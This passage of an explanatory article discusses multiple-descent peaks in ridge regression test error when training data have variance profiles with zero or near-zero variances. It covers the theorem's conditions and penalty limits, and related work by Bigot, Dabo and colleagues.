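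The test error had two peaks as n varied. If half of each training set is real and the generated half varies along 1,024 directions, the two-group rule predicts peaks at n = 10,240 and n = 2,048, or p/n = 0.6 and 3. These positions are rough because the first 500 principal components account for nearly all the variance of the generated data, and counting only those would move the second peak to n = 1,000, or p/n = 6.1.

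The experiment shows that pooling with low-rank synthetic data can produce a second peak for realistic inputs. The theorem does not strictly apply, because expression data are not Gaussian and the real and generated covariances need not share axes. Huang and colleagues also generated the labels artificially, from a linear function with equal coefficients plus noise, so the result does not show that predicting a clinical outcome from such a pool would produce two peaks.

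### Exact zeros and the size of the penalty

The theorem covers data variances that are exactly zero, but real tables more often contain very small ones. In the small matrix with three private directions, p = n = 4 and the variance is 3σ². If its zeros are replaced with a small data variance ε, the graph joins every observation to every direction and all four observations are forced. The infinite peak at p = n then returns, however small ε is.

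This happens because the model can now fit all four labels. The direction c can fit only one of the labels of observations 3 and 4. To fit the other, the model uses the private directions, along which these observations barely vary, so it needs coefficients of order 1/√ε. New inputs from the distribution of observations 1 and 2 vary by about 1 along the same directions, so their predictions have squared errors of order 1/ε.

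Which of the two descriptions applies depends on the size of the ridge penalty λ relative to ε. If λ is much larger than ε, ridge regression suppresses these large coefficients and the curve looks as it does with exact zeros. If λ is much smaller than ε, the infinite peak is at p = n and the error can be very large over a wide range around it. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, very small data variances reproduced the peaks seen with exact zeros, and moderate variances softened them. They leave the theory of this intermediate case open.

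The penalty also limits what the theorem guarantees at ordinary sample sizes. The proof requires λ to stay above n^(−1/12), which is about 0.32 for a million observations. With isotropic data, a penalty of that size lowers the peak at p = n to about 0.5σ². The theorem proves that the peaks grow without bound as n increases, but the direct evidence for tall peaks with a few hundred observations comes from the simulations, which used almost no penalty. Huang and colleagues expect the same limits with zero penalty, but proving this requires tighter control of the smallest nonzero singular value.

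Two further conditions limit the theoretical results more than the simulations suggest. The proof that the variance diverges covers only sequences of designs that repeat one small pattern exactly, like the blocks of t rows and columns above, not designs that merely approach a forced configuration. The formula for the bias requires the absolute values of the coefficients to sum to less than n^(1/4), which holds for a signal concentrated on few directions, but the equal coefficients in the simulations sum to √p, which is far larger. The variance is unaffected because it does not depend on the signal.

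### Other work on variance profiles

Bigot, Dabo and Male (*High-dimensional analysis of ridge regression for non-identically distributed data*, 2024) had already derived the test error of ridge regression for data with a variance profile. Their formulas for a positive penalty allow variances of zero. For the unpenalized interpolant, they assume that all data variances stay above a fixed positive number and that p/n stays away from 1, so these results cover small variances but not the zeros that Huang and colleagues study.

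They found that data with unequal variances give the same error as isotropic data, with one peak at p = n, if the variances have the same average in every row and every column. Other variance profiles gave what they call triple and quadruple descent. In one such profile, 25 of the 100 observations had a variance of 1 along three quarters of the directions and 0.0005 along the rest, and the other 75 had these two values swapped.

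Bigot and colleagues could compute these curves but had no rule for where the peaks fall. They noticed that the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX/n stayed close to zero for p/n between about 0.25 and 3, and suggested that this might explain the extra peaks. The zero pattern explains this range. If we treat variances of 0.0005 as zero, the two groups have square blocks at p/n = 1/3 and p/n = 3. Between these values, the smaller group has fewer observations than strong directions, while the larger group has more. The strong directions alone cannot fit all of the larger group's labels, so the model also uses entries with a variance of 0.0005, which produce eigenvalues of about that size.

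They also proved that, for random coefficients, the best penalty does not depend on the variance profile and is the same as for isotropic data. The Bayesian argument from the isotropic case also applies here, so tuning the penalty removes these peaks too if the sample grows while the mix of groups stays the same. Generalised cross-validation chose a penalty close to the best one, but not exactly equal to it.

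A variance profile in the inputs does not always carry over to the features that a model fits. Dabo and Bigot (2025), in *High-dimensional ridge regression with random features for non-identically distributed data*, simulated Gaussian inputs whose variances matched those of the pixels in images of handwritten digits, with a separate profile for each of the ten digits. They fitted n = 300 observations by random-feature regression and varied the number of features, p. The error had a single peak, near p = n, which sharpened as the penalty shrank. This is probably because each random feature combines all 784 pixels, so it varies for every image even where some pixels are constant, and the feature matrix has no pattern of zeros.
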